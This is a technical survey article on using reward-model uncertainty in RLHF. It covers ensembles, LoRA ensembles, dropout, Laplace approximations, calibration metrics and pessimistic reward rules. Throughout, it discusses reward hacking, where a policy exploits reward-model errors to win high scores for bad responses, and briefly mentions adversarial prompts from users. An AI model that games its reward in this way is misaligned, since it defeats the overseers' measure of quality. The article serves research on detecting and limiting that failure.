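# Using reward-model uncertainty to steer language models away from unreliable and adversarial inputs

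## Reward models, fine-tuning and the case for heeding uncertainty

Uncertainty-aware fine-tuning is a family of methods for training a language model against a fallible measure of quality. The measure comes from a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much people would like that response. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy because it gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, but some of those responses are bad. Uncertainty-aware methods also estimate how uncertain each score is, and use that estimate to steer the policy away from responses whose scores may be unreliable. More ambitious versions would also have the policy refuse, ask for clarification or hand over to a person when every answer looks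 uncertain, including on prompts that users write to make it misbehave.

The wider procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model by sampling its responses and rating each one with the reward model.

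### From comparisons to a score

Most people would struggle to put a number on the quality of a piece of advice, but can say which of two pieces they prefer. Preference data therefore consists of a prompt x with two responses and a record of which one the annotator chose. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two rewards:

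P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, gives the loss to minimise as the average of −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss is close to zero when the preferred response leads by a wide margin, and it grows steadily as the rejected response's lead increases.

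The training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so these comparisons can't establish whether a response that scores 3 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 2 on another. The score is also a single number that doesn't show whether the training data contained thousands of similar comparisons or none.

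### Training the policy against the score

The obvious next step, to maximise the expected reward and nothing else, works badly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy under that objective puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, and would do so even if the reward were perfect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the other standard reason for caution: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore usually charge the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref, often the model as it stood after instruction training:

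maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

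This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

To see why, let Z(x) be the sum of the right-hand side over all responses, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For each prompt, the objective then equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is largest when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this result as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Actual training only approximates this optimum.

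The exponential determines how much damage a reward error does. Suppose the reference model finds two responses equally likely, but the reward model mistakenly scores one of them two points higher. The optimal policy then gives the overrated response about 7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times as often when β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the optimal policy, but language models give some small probability to almost any string.

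Best-of-n sampling is simpler than fine-tuning because it leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The developer samples n responses to a prompt and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Each answer requires n generations, and a larger n selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

### How optimization finds the errors

Searching harder for high-scoring responses can do harm where the score is inaccurate, but measuring that harm would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimized a policy against a small model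 and used the gold model to measure the change in true quality. This became the standard test design in the field.

The small model's score kept climbing while the gold reward rose, flattened and fell, a pattern called overoptimization. Gao and colleagues measured optimization by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n they computed this as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The gold reward followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the divergence and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. In the best-of-n formula, a is the early gain per unit of distance and b is the rate at which errors reduce that gain, so the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger reward models had a smaller b, and so a later peak.

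Part of the shortfall is ordinary selection bias. If a score equals true quality plus random noise, the highest-scoring of many responses will tend to have both high quality and noise that raises its score. Gao and colleagues show, however, that well-behaved noise only slows the gains in true quality and cannot make it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses leaving the region that the reward model's training data covered. For example, if longer answers are always better in the data, the reward model learns that length is good, and optimization then produces answers far longer than any annotator saw, where the rule no longer holds. Optimization itself drives responses out of the region, because a policy that stayed among familiar responses would have little more reward to gain.

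Lukas and co-authors give a theoretical account of the same mechanism in a LessWrong summary of a paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML. They imagine a reward model that correctly penalises harmful answers in ordinary prose, but whose training data contain almost no harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. The reward model can overrate that style with almost no increase in its average error, and optimization then favours the style. Their general result is that if the behaviour of some bad policy has total probability below ε in the training data, then some reward model with average error below ε makes that policy optimal. They prove a similar result, under a stricter condition, for training with a penalty such as the KL term. These are worst-case results, and Lukas and co-authors grant that neural networks usually do better, but the results show that low error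 on held-out comparisons does not guarantee a good policy.

More data delays overoptimization, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-reward design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under their theory, the permitted KL divergence should grow with that logarithm, so ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more units of divergence. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses rather than training a policy. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted the results almost equally well, so the slow growth is better supported than its exact form.

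The KL penalty is a blunt remedy for these problems. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it acted like early stopping and brought no measurable gain in gold reward at a given divergence, though they warn that this finding may depend on training settings. The reason may be that the KL penalty depends on distance from the reference model, so it penalizes an unusual response equally whether the reward model has good data about it or none. An uncertainty penalty, if it worked, would penalize only the responses the reward model has no data about.

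### Attacks from outside and from within

Writers on this subject use "adversarial" in two senses. An adversarial prompt is an input that a user writes to make the policy behave badly, such as a request for dangerous instructions disguised as a story. An adversarial response is a poor response that the reward model scores highly, which the policy finds through its own optimization, without an attacker. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, treats the second as more worrying for alignment, because training a system on an overseer's scores inherently puts it in an adversarial relationship with that overseer. The system doesn't have to be cunning, since gradient descent alone can act as the adversary. The essay notes that reward models have given high scores to gibberish.

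Adversarial responses appear during training, when the reward model is running and a developer can compute its uncertainty for every sample. Adversarial prompts mostly arrive after release, when the reward model is normally no longer running unless the developer keeps it as a filter or for best-of-n sampling. Either can also occur without the other. For example, a user may trick the policy into a harmful answer that the reward model would correctly have scored low, possibly with low uncertainty.

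### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little relevant data, and more data would reduce it. For example, a few hundred labelled comparisons in the style of the harmful answer full of cat emojis would settle how to score it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real disagreement in the judgements. If half of all annotators prefer a terse summary and half prefer a chatty one, asking a thousand more won't change the split. Such disagreement is common. Korbak and colleagues cite two early RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

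A single reward model's predicted preference cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose ten reward models each give a 50% chance that people prefer response A to response B. Their predictions are identical, so the uncertainty is all aleatoric. Now suppose five give 95% and five give 5%. The average is still 50%, but the predictions conflict, so most of the uncertainty is epistemic. The standard decomposition in *RewardUQ* splits the total variance into the variance of the models' predictions (epistemic) and the average variance within each prediction (aleatoric). These are 0 and 0.25 in the first case, and about 0.20 and 0.05 in the second.

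The proposal needs epistemic uncertainty specifically, because penalising aleatoric uncertainty would steer the policy away from matters of taste, where either answer would be acceptable. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) estimate both kinds but treat a high value of either as a reason to discard or penalise a score, partly because the two are hard to tell apart.

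### Where learned rewards remain in use

Learned reward models no longer supply all the reward in language-model training. The November 2026 version of Lambert's book lists RLHF as one component of post-training, the work that follows general pretraining. RLHF dominates the stage concerned with style and hard-to-quantify preferences. Another component is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, supplies the score. Both use the KL-penalised objective, and according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), only the source of the reward differs. Automatic checks also have loopholes, but uncertainty about a learned score will not reveal them. How much each laboratory relies on either source is hard to establish. Lambert says cutting-edge research is often hidden inside large technology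 companies, and his book describes a general recipe, not any one company's current practice.

### The argument and its premises

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, were early to suggest that reinforcement learning on language should be risk-averse where the reward estimate is uncertain. Gopalan (2024) illustrated the idea simply in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, a talk on work with Debangshu Banerjee. Gopalan and Banerjee trained ten reward models independently on the same standard dataset and had them score one harmless answer about Superman, and the scores differed widely. Gopalan recommends that the policy not move far in directions where the reward estimate is uncertain, which amounts to maximising a cautious lower estimate of the reward. Other approaches discard uncertain samples instead.

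As a defence against both unreliable and adversarial inputs, the proposal rests on six premises:

1. Developers can measure the reward model's uncertainty, at a cost that training can bear.
2. Penalising that uncertainty changes what the policy does.
3. Uncertainty is high where the reward is wrong. A reward model that is confidently mistaken gives the penalty nothing to act on.
4. The policy has a safe alternative to answering. If every response to a prompt carries the same penalty, the penalty cancels out of the formula for π*, and the policy answers exactly as before.
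5. Adversarial prompts look uncertain, even though many of them ask in fluent language for things the reward model has seen often.
6. The cost in helpfulness is acceptable. A policy that declined every request would run few risks and be useless.

A developer who only wants to limit overoptimization needs measurable uncertainty, an effective penalty and a good match between uncertainty and error. The remaining premises matter when the developer also wants a policy that holds back on bad inputs. Early results were discouraging even for limiting overoptimization. Gleave and Irving trained a group of reward models, each with a different random resample of the comparisons and a different initialisation of the final layer, and found that the group's epistemic uncertainty correlated only weakly with its actual errors. They concluded that pretraining would have to change to support such estimates,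 for example by training several language models.

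## How a reward model's uncertainty is measured

An ordinary reward model returns one score, r(x,y). An uncertainty estimator adds a second number, u(x,y), which should be large when the score is based on little relevant data. Together they give a range, r(x,y) ± c·u(x,y), where the developer chooses c. Most estimators calculate u from how much the score varies among reward models that fit the training comparisons about equally well. They differ mainly in how they produce those models and how many computing resources this takes.

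### Full ensembles

The most direct method is to train several reward models and compare their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fine-tuned five copies of one pretrained model on the same comparisons with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, and it determined the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. They trained every copy on the full dataset because training on less data made the models worse. The average of the five scores serves as r, and their standard deviation can serve as u.

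The reward models in an ensemble give similar scores when the training data contain many relevant comparisons, because every model has to fit them. Without relevant comparisons, the scores depend on random differences in training and can diverge. More relevant comparisons would bring the scores closer together, so their spread measures epistemic uncertainty.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models trained on the same data can differ. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out preferences about summaries and dialogue, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of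 16 responses was best more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, so an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning understates the uncertainty. Repeating the pretraining gives a more varied ensemble, but few developers could afford it for a large model.

### Sharing most of the network

Even without extra pretraining, a full ensemble needs a lot of memory. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) could not use three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models during reinforcement learning because all three had to be loaded at once, so they tried two ways to share parameters among the models.

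In a linear-head ensemble, all members share the body of the network, and each has its own final layer, which turns the body's output into a score. This adds only a few thousand parameters per member. But every head works from the same features, which limits how much the members can differ.

A LoRA ensemble lets its members differ slightly more by giving each its own adapter as well as its own head. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product BA of two thin trainable matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together have about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W. Zhang and colleagues found that training adapters alone worked poorly because the shared body had not been trained to predict rewards. They therefore trained the body and heads on one preference dataset, then the adapters and heads on another.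 In best-of-n sampling, this ensemble did about as well as three separate models.

Small adapters on a shared base model can still end up much alike. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, added a training term that pushes them apart. The term increases the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the adapters' stacked A matrices, relative to the stack's overall size. For example, if two adapters have single-row A matrices, this ratio is 1 when both rows are (1, 0) and about 1.41 when the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The five-member ensemble had 1.25% as many trainable parameters as its 7-billion-parameter base model has in total.

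They then tracked u while a policy moved away from its starting point. With plain adapters, u rose sharply early on, which made it hard to tell good responses from those of an over-optimized policy. With the extra term, u rose gradually. This is encouraging, but the term acts on the adapters' weights without regard to the data, so it makes the members different without ensuring that their scores differ most where data are scarce.

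### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero during training, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off afterward. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single trained network by leaving dropout on, scoring the same response several times with different random selections, and taking the mean and standard deviation of the scores.

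*RewardUQ* tests a version of dropout with 20 random selections, applied to a policy trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of a separate reward model. DPO trains a language model on comparisons directly. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy π* shows that such a policy contains an implicit reward, β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The spread in this implicit reward across the selections is u. The size of u depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer sets, so in principle the same network would look more or less certain depending on that choice. *RewardUQ* tried rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

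### The Laplace approximation

A Bayesian estimator needs only one trained model, because it calculates which other parameter values would have fitted the data nearly as well. The simplest case is a linear head. The body of the network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the embedding z, and the head computes the score θᵀz, where θ is a list of learned weights. Before training, the method assumes that each weight follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ.

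The exact distribution of the weights after training is intractable. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights, with covariance matrix H⁻¹. The matrix H describes how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their fitted values:

H = λI + Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and I is the identity matrix. The factor w equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference, so a comparison that the model finds close counts for more. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in setting w to 1, which makes H cheap to update as data arrive. Since the weights have covariance H⁻¹, the score θᵀz has variance zᵀH⁻¹z, and its standard deviation is

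u(x,y) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Suppose embeddings have just two coordinates, one for politeness and one for the amount of code. The data are 99 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of politeness and contain equal amounts of code. With λ = 1 and w = 1, H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so H⁻¹ has 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal. A polite response with no code, z = (1, 0), gets u = √0.01 = 0.1. A response with z = (0, 1) gets u = 1, ten times as much, because the data contain no information about how people value code. Adding three comparisons between responses that differ only by one unit of code would raise the second diagonal entry of H to 4 and halve that uncertainty to 0.5.

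In this simplified form, H does not depend on which response people preferred, because reversing every label flips the sign of each difference z⁺ − z⁻ but leaves the product of the difference with itself unchanged. The estimate therefore measures how well the data cover a direction. If annotators made the same mistake in all 99 comparisons, u would still be 0.1.

For a head with 4,096 weights, H has about 17 million entries, which is easy to handle, but for all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter network it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹. As a compromise, *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies the approximation to the weights of LoRA adapters. After training a reward model in the usual way, the method computes the curvature around the fitted adapter weights and treats the score as a linear function of small changes in them. The variance has the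 same form as before, with the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights in place of z. The original scores are unchanged. However, the approximation describes only models close to the fitted one, whereas separately trained ensemble members can reach quite different solutions.

### Heads that predict a distribution

A network can also output its own uncertainty. Lou and colleagues train a head that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. The training data are absolute ratings R of single responses. For one attribute, the loss is

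log s + (R − μ)²/(2s²), plus a constant

A small predicted standard deviation s increases the penalty for any error, while a large s adds to the loss even when the prediction is right. The loss is lowest when s² equals the average squared error. If half of all raters score a response 1 and half score it 5, the best prediction is μ = 3 and s = 2. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not reduce s, so the head learns aleatoric uncertainty.

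Lou and colleagues also tried a simpler loss, the squared error of a reward drawn at random from the predicted distribution. It produced a better reward model but a worse measure of uncertainty. For a predicted mean μ, predicted standard deviation s and target reward R, the average loss is (μ − R)² + s². This is smallest when s is zero, so training pushes the head to predict little uncertainty even when μ is inaccurate.

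A normal distribution around 3 describes those split raters badly, since none of them chose 3. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) instead predicts a set of quantiles, the values below which given shares of the ratings fall. For the 10% quantile, the training loss adds 0.9 for each point by which the prediction is above a rating and 0.1 for each point by which it is below, so the total is lowest when a tenth of the ratings lie below the prediction. For the split raters, the lower quantiles would be 1 and the upper ones 5, so the output reflects both groups. A second network weights the attributes according to the prompt and combines their quantiles.

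Both methods need absolute ratings. Comparisons would be a poor substitute because they give little basis for telling whether a reward is noisy or two rewards are close. *RewardUQ* explains that adding noise to the rewards pulls the predicted preference towards 50%. A small gap between the two rewards has the same effect.

Neither loss determines what the head outputs for a response unlike its training data. Lou and colleagues used arithmetic problems as a stand-in for unfamiliar inputs and found that the predicted variance rose. To measure epistemic uncertainty, they also trained three such models and took the largest gap between their rewards, which rose too.

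In a more recent design, from *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026), the reward model receives a few example comparisons along with the responses to score. It outputs a utility and a confidence score for each response. For a pair of responses, a Beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1, describes the probability of preferring one to the other. The two utilities set the distribution's mean, and the confidence scores set how tightly it concentrates around that mean.

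A theorem in the same paper suggests caution in interpreting this apparent epistemic uncertainty. For a single comparison, the loss is lowest when the concentration equals 2 + N/λ, where N is the number of examples supplied and λ is the strength of a penalty in the loss. With λ = 1, the optimal concentration is 3 for one example and 18 for sixteen. It depends on how many examples the model has, so with the same number of examples, a familiar response gets the same value as a strange one.

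The table compares the methods' computational requirements. M, L and A are the numbers of parameters in the body of the network, a scoring layer and an adapter, respectively, and k is the number of members or repetitions. The counts for the three ensembles come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Estimator | Parameters to hold | Work to score a response | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | k(M + L) | k full passes | Epistemic |
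| Linear-head ensemble | M + kL | One pass, then k small layers | Epistemic |
| LoRA ensemble | M + kL + kA | k passes with different adapters | Epistemic |
| Dropout before the last layer | M + L | One pass, then the last layer k times | Epistemic |
| Bayesian linear head | M + L, and a matrix of L² entries | One pass and a matrix product | Epistemic |
| Mean-variance or quantile head | M and a few output layers | One pass | Aleatoric |

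### The free constant

The comparison loss doesn't change when a reward model adds a constant, C(x), to all its scores for a prompt x. This constant can differ between the models in an ensemble, which can make the ensemble's uncertainty estimate useless.

Suppose model A scores two responses 3 and 1, and model B scores them 13 and 11. Both models score the first response two points higher, so both predict that 88% of people would prefer it. Although their predictions are identical, the variance of their scores for each response is 25, because each score is five points from the average.

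If the extra variance were the same for every response, it would cancel out when a policy chooses among answers to one prompt, but it would still mislead a filter that discards any score above a fixed level of uncertainty. The extra variance can also hide real disagreement. Suppose A gives a third response 3 and B gives it 10. A rates it the same as the first response, while B rates it three points lower, so the models disagree about how the two responses compare. But the raw scores are only seven points apart, so the variance falls to 12.25, and the one response the models disagree about appears to be the most certain. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that taking the lowest or median score also fails. In this example, the lowest score always comes from A, so B's scores have no effect.

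Their remedy is to add a centring term to the loss for each training pair:

η · (r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻))²

Here η is a small positive number. The term is zero when the two scores sum to zero, whatever the gap between them. It becomes zero for A if its scores shift from 3 and 1 to 1 and −1, and for B if its scores shift from 13 and 11 to the same values. The variance then drops to zero, as it should. A small η is enough, because the shift does not affect the comparison loss. *RewardUQ* includes the same term and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

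Centring gives a prompt with two excellent responses the same average score as a prompt with two terrible ones, so scores still cannot be compared across prompts. The models also learn centring from the training pairs, so their scores may be less well centred on unfamiliar prompts, where the uncertainty estimate matters most.

With a linear head, too, uncertainty about each response's reward can be high even when there is little uncertainty about which response is better. In the two-dimensional example with 99 comparisons, responses with embeddings (3, 5) and (1, 5) each get u ≈ 5 because they contain a lot of code. But they contain the same amount of code, so the difference between their embeddings is (2, 0), for which u is only 0.2.

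One way to remove the constant C(x) is to measure uncertainty about a pair of responses. Gleave and Irving take the variance of the ensemble members' predicted preferences, where C(x) cancels out. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on absolute ratings don't have this problem, because the ratings fix the level of each score.

### What calibration shows

Researchers usually test probability forecasts for calibration. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), they group comparisons by predicted preference and measure the gap between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each group. If people chose the favoured response in 70% of the cases where the model predicted 80%, that group's gap is 0.1. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by group size.

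Published values are not always comparable. Zhai and colleagues report errors between 0.48 and 0.52, which would be very poor by the usual standard. But they rescale the scores first, and their formula appears to group comparisons by the difference in score between the preferred response and the other one. A comparison counts as correct whenever the preferred response scores higher, so the accuracy in almost every group is 0 or 1 by construction.

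ECE also doesn't test u, because its formula uses only the predicted preference. *RewardUQ* therefore tests the ranges too. Suppose two responses have scores of 2 ± 0.5 and 1 ± 0.5. The gap between them could be anywhere from 0 to 2, so the predicted preference lies between 50% and 88%. The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) measures how far actual frequencies fall outside such bounds. Its flaw is that a model can get a perfect EBCE by always giving bounds of 0% and 100%.

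To reward useful ranges, *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident when the ranges of the two responses do not overlap. Let W be the share of comparisons that the model gets right, CT the share that are confident and right, and CF the share that are confident and wrong. The ranking score is

CT/(W + α(1 − W)) − CF/((1 − W) + αW), with α = 0.2

A model that gets 80% of comparisons right, with CT = 40% and CF = 4%, scores 0.48 − 0.11, or about 0.37. If u is set to zero everywhere, every prediction is confident, so CT becomes 80%, CF becomes 20%, and the score rises to about 0.40. A model with no uncertainty estimate therefore scores higher than one whose confident predictions are right 91% of the time. This means a high ranking score alone does not show that u is informative. To guard against this, *RewardUQ* requires a low ECE and EBCE when it selects settings for each method.

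### An early test against known errors

Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that reward models can be well calibrated even when estimates of their epistemic uncertainty are poor. They trained reward models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The predicted preferences matched the actual frequencies well, and the match improved with larger models and more data.

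They then tested whether the ensemble's uncertainty could guide data collection, which is known as active learning. If this uncertainty shows where data are lacking, the model should learn more from labels on the most uncertain comparisons than from labels on random ones. At each step, the method drew 16 comparisons and selected one to be labelled, up to a total of 4,096 labels. Choosing the comparison on which the ensemble members disagreed most did no better than choosing at random. Neither did choosing the one whose predicted preference was closest to 50%, perhaps because many such comparisons are genuine toss-ups from which the model can learn little.

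Active learning could have failed for other reasons, such as all comparisons being equally informative, so Gleave and Irving tested directly whether an ensemble's disagreement tracked its error. They trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted preferences as the truth. They then drew artificial labels from those predictions, trained ensembles on a portion of the labels, and measured each ensemble's error on every comparison. The rank correlation between error and disagreement was 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42. Even the higher figure accounts for only about 13% of the variation. Giving each member a different resample of the data made no significant difference.

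They suspected that the members were too similar because all of them started from one pretrained model. Earlier researchers had gotten good results with ensembles in simulated robotics and Atari games, where they trained every member from scratch. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that separate pretraining runs increase disagreement, which fits this explanation. The original experiment covered one narrow task and used models that are tiny by current standards, so the exact correlations may not carry over.

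### The 2026 comparison

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compared four estimators: 20 small neural-network heads on a shared body, 8 LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout on a DPO policy, and the Bayesian linear head. The researchers built them on Qwen 3, a family of general-purpose language models, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on versions of Qwen 3 that other developers had tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. They trained the estimators on three preference datasets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning.

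The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but it fell behind the ensemble of small heads on one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The small heads and the Bayesian head, which keep the body frozen, improved greatly when the body came from an existing reward model. When it came from general-purpose Qwen 3, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which adjust the whole network. This makes sense for the Bayesian head in particular, because u depends entirely on the embedding z and so can't reflect differences between responses that z leaves out.

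The ranking score improved less and less as models grew. Confident correct predictions became more common, but confident errors did not fall as quickly, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models. Calibration was similar across methods, with an expected calibration error (ECE) typically below 0.1. One exception was the ensemble of small heads, whose bounds became much less reliable on the 32-billion-parameter general-purpose model.

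Different estimators produce values of u on different scales. *RewardUQ* set the multiplier c to 2 for the small heads and for dropout, but to 0.5 for the Bayesian head. A developer who switches estimators must therefore retune any threshold or penalty based on u.

The researchers left out policy training to judge the estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning. Their rankings of the estimates therefore apply to fixed pairs of responses from a benchmark, whereas a policy in training produces new responses and shifts towards those that the reward model scores too highly.

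## Lowering the reward where the reward model is uncertain

A developer who has a score and an uncertainty estimate for each response can lower the score where the uncertainty is high. Researchers call this pessimism. The rest of best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning stays the same. Pessimistic methods differ in how much they subtract from the score and in whether they assess each response separately or the policy as a whole.

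### Three rules for an ensemble

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to turn the scores r₁, …, r_k of an ensemble into a single reward:

- the mean, r̄ = (1/k) Σ rᵢ
- the minimum, min rᵢ, which they call worst-case optimization
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, r̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)², which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization

Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt:

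| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | about 2.0 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

B wins under the mean, and A wins under the other two rules. The mean dilutes individual errors but is not pessimistic, so if one of the five models overrates a response by ten points, the mean still rises by two. The minimum gives stronger protection, because it overrates a response only if every member does. But any one member can cause a good response to be rejected by scoring it too low. If B is excellent and the fifth model is mistaken, both pessimistic rules discard the better answer.

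The variance rule lies between these extremes, and λ sets how heavily it penalizes uncertainty. B's variance is 4 and A's is 0.004, so B ranks above A until λ reaches about 0.25. Variance is measured in squared units of reward, so the effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

### One formula behind the three rules

The three rules look like separate inventions, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them all from one expression. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity with distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score a probability of 1/k. They then imagine an adversary who replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average reward as low as possible, but who pays a charge for moving away from p. The effective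 reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

r̃ = minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

The solution follows the same steps as the one for the optimal policy π*. Let M = E_p[exp(−r/β)], and let Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β)/M, which is p tilted towards low rewards. Substituting Q* into the expression shows that the adversary's total equals β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log M. The first term is zero when Q equals Q*, which leaves

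r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

When β is very large, the adversary cannot afford to move away from p, and r̃ becomes the mean. When β is close to zero, moving is almost free, so the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and r̃ becomes the minimum. In between, r̃ can be expanded in powers of 1/β:

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here μ is the mean, σ² is the variance and κ₃ measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero, so the variance rule is exact, with λ = 1/(2β).

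Ensemble scores are not necessarily normally distributed, and B's are far from it. The table compares B's exact effective reward with the one given by the variance rule.

| β | Exact effective reward | Variance rule, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −5.00 |

At β = 0.25, the adversary puts nearly all the probability on the model that scored B at −1. The charge for doing so is β log 5, or about 0.4, so the effective reward is about −0.6. The variance rule gives −5, which is lower than any member's score and which no weighting of the five scores could produce. (Hahami and colleagues divide by k − 1 when they estimate the variance, which would give −7.)

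The variance rule can also penalize a response too heavily, because it treats an unusually high score the same as an unusually low one. Suppose the five models give a third response 2.2, 2.2, 2.2, 2.2 and 7.2. All five score it above A, but its variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the rule gives it 1.2 and it loses to A. The exact formula with β = 1 gives it about 2.4, so it beats A.

The derivation also shows that uncertainty alone does not justify pessimism. In the Bayesian reading of RLHF, exp(r/β) is the evidence for a response. Averaging that evidence over the possible rewards gives an effective reward of +β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean reward. For B at β = 0.25, it is about 3.9, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the chance that B is excellent. If the policy's KL penalty has the same β, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by the arithmetic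 mean of the members' exp(rᵢ/β) under this optimistic rule, by their geometric mean under the mean rule, and by their harmonic mean under the pessimistic formula. The argument for the pessimistic formula is that optimization tends to select responses that the reward model overrates.

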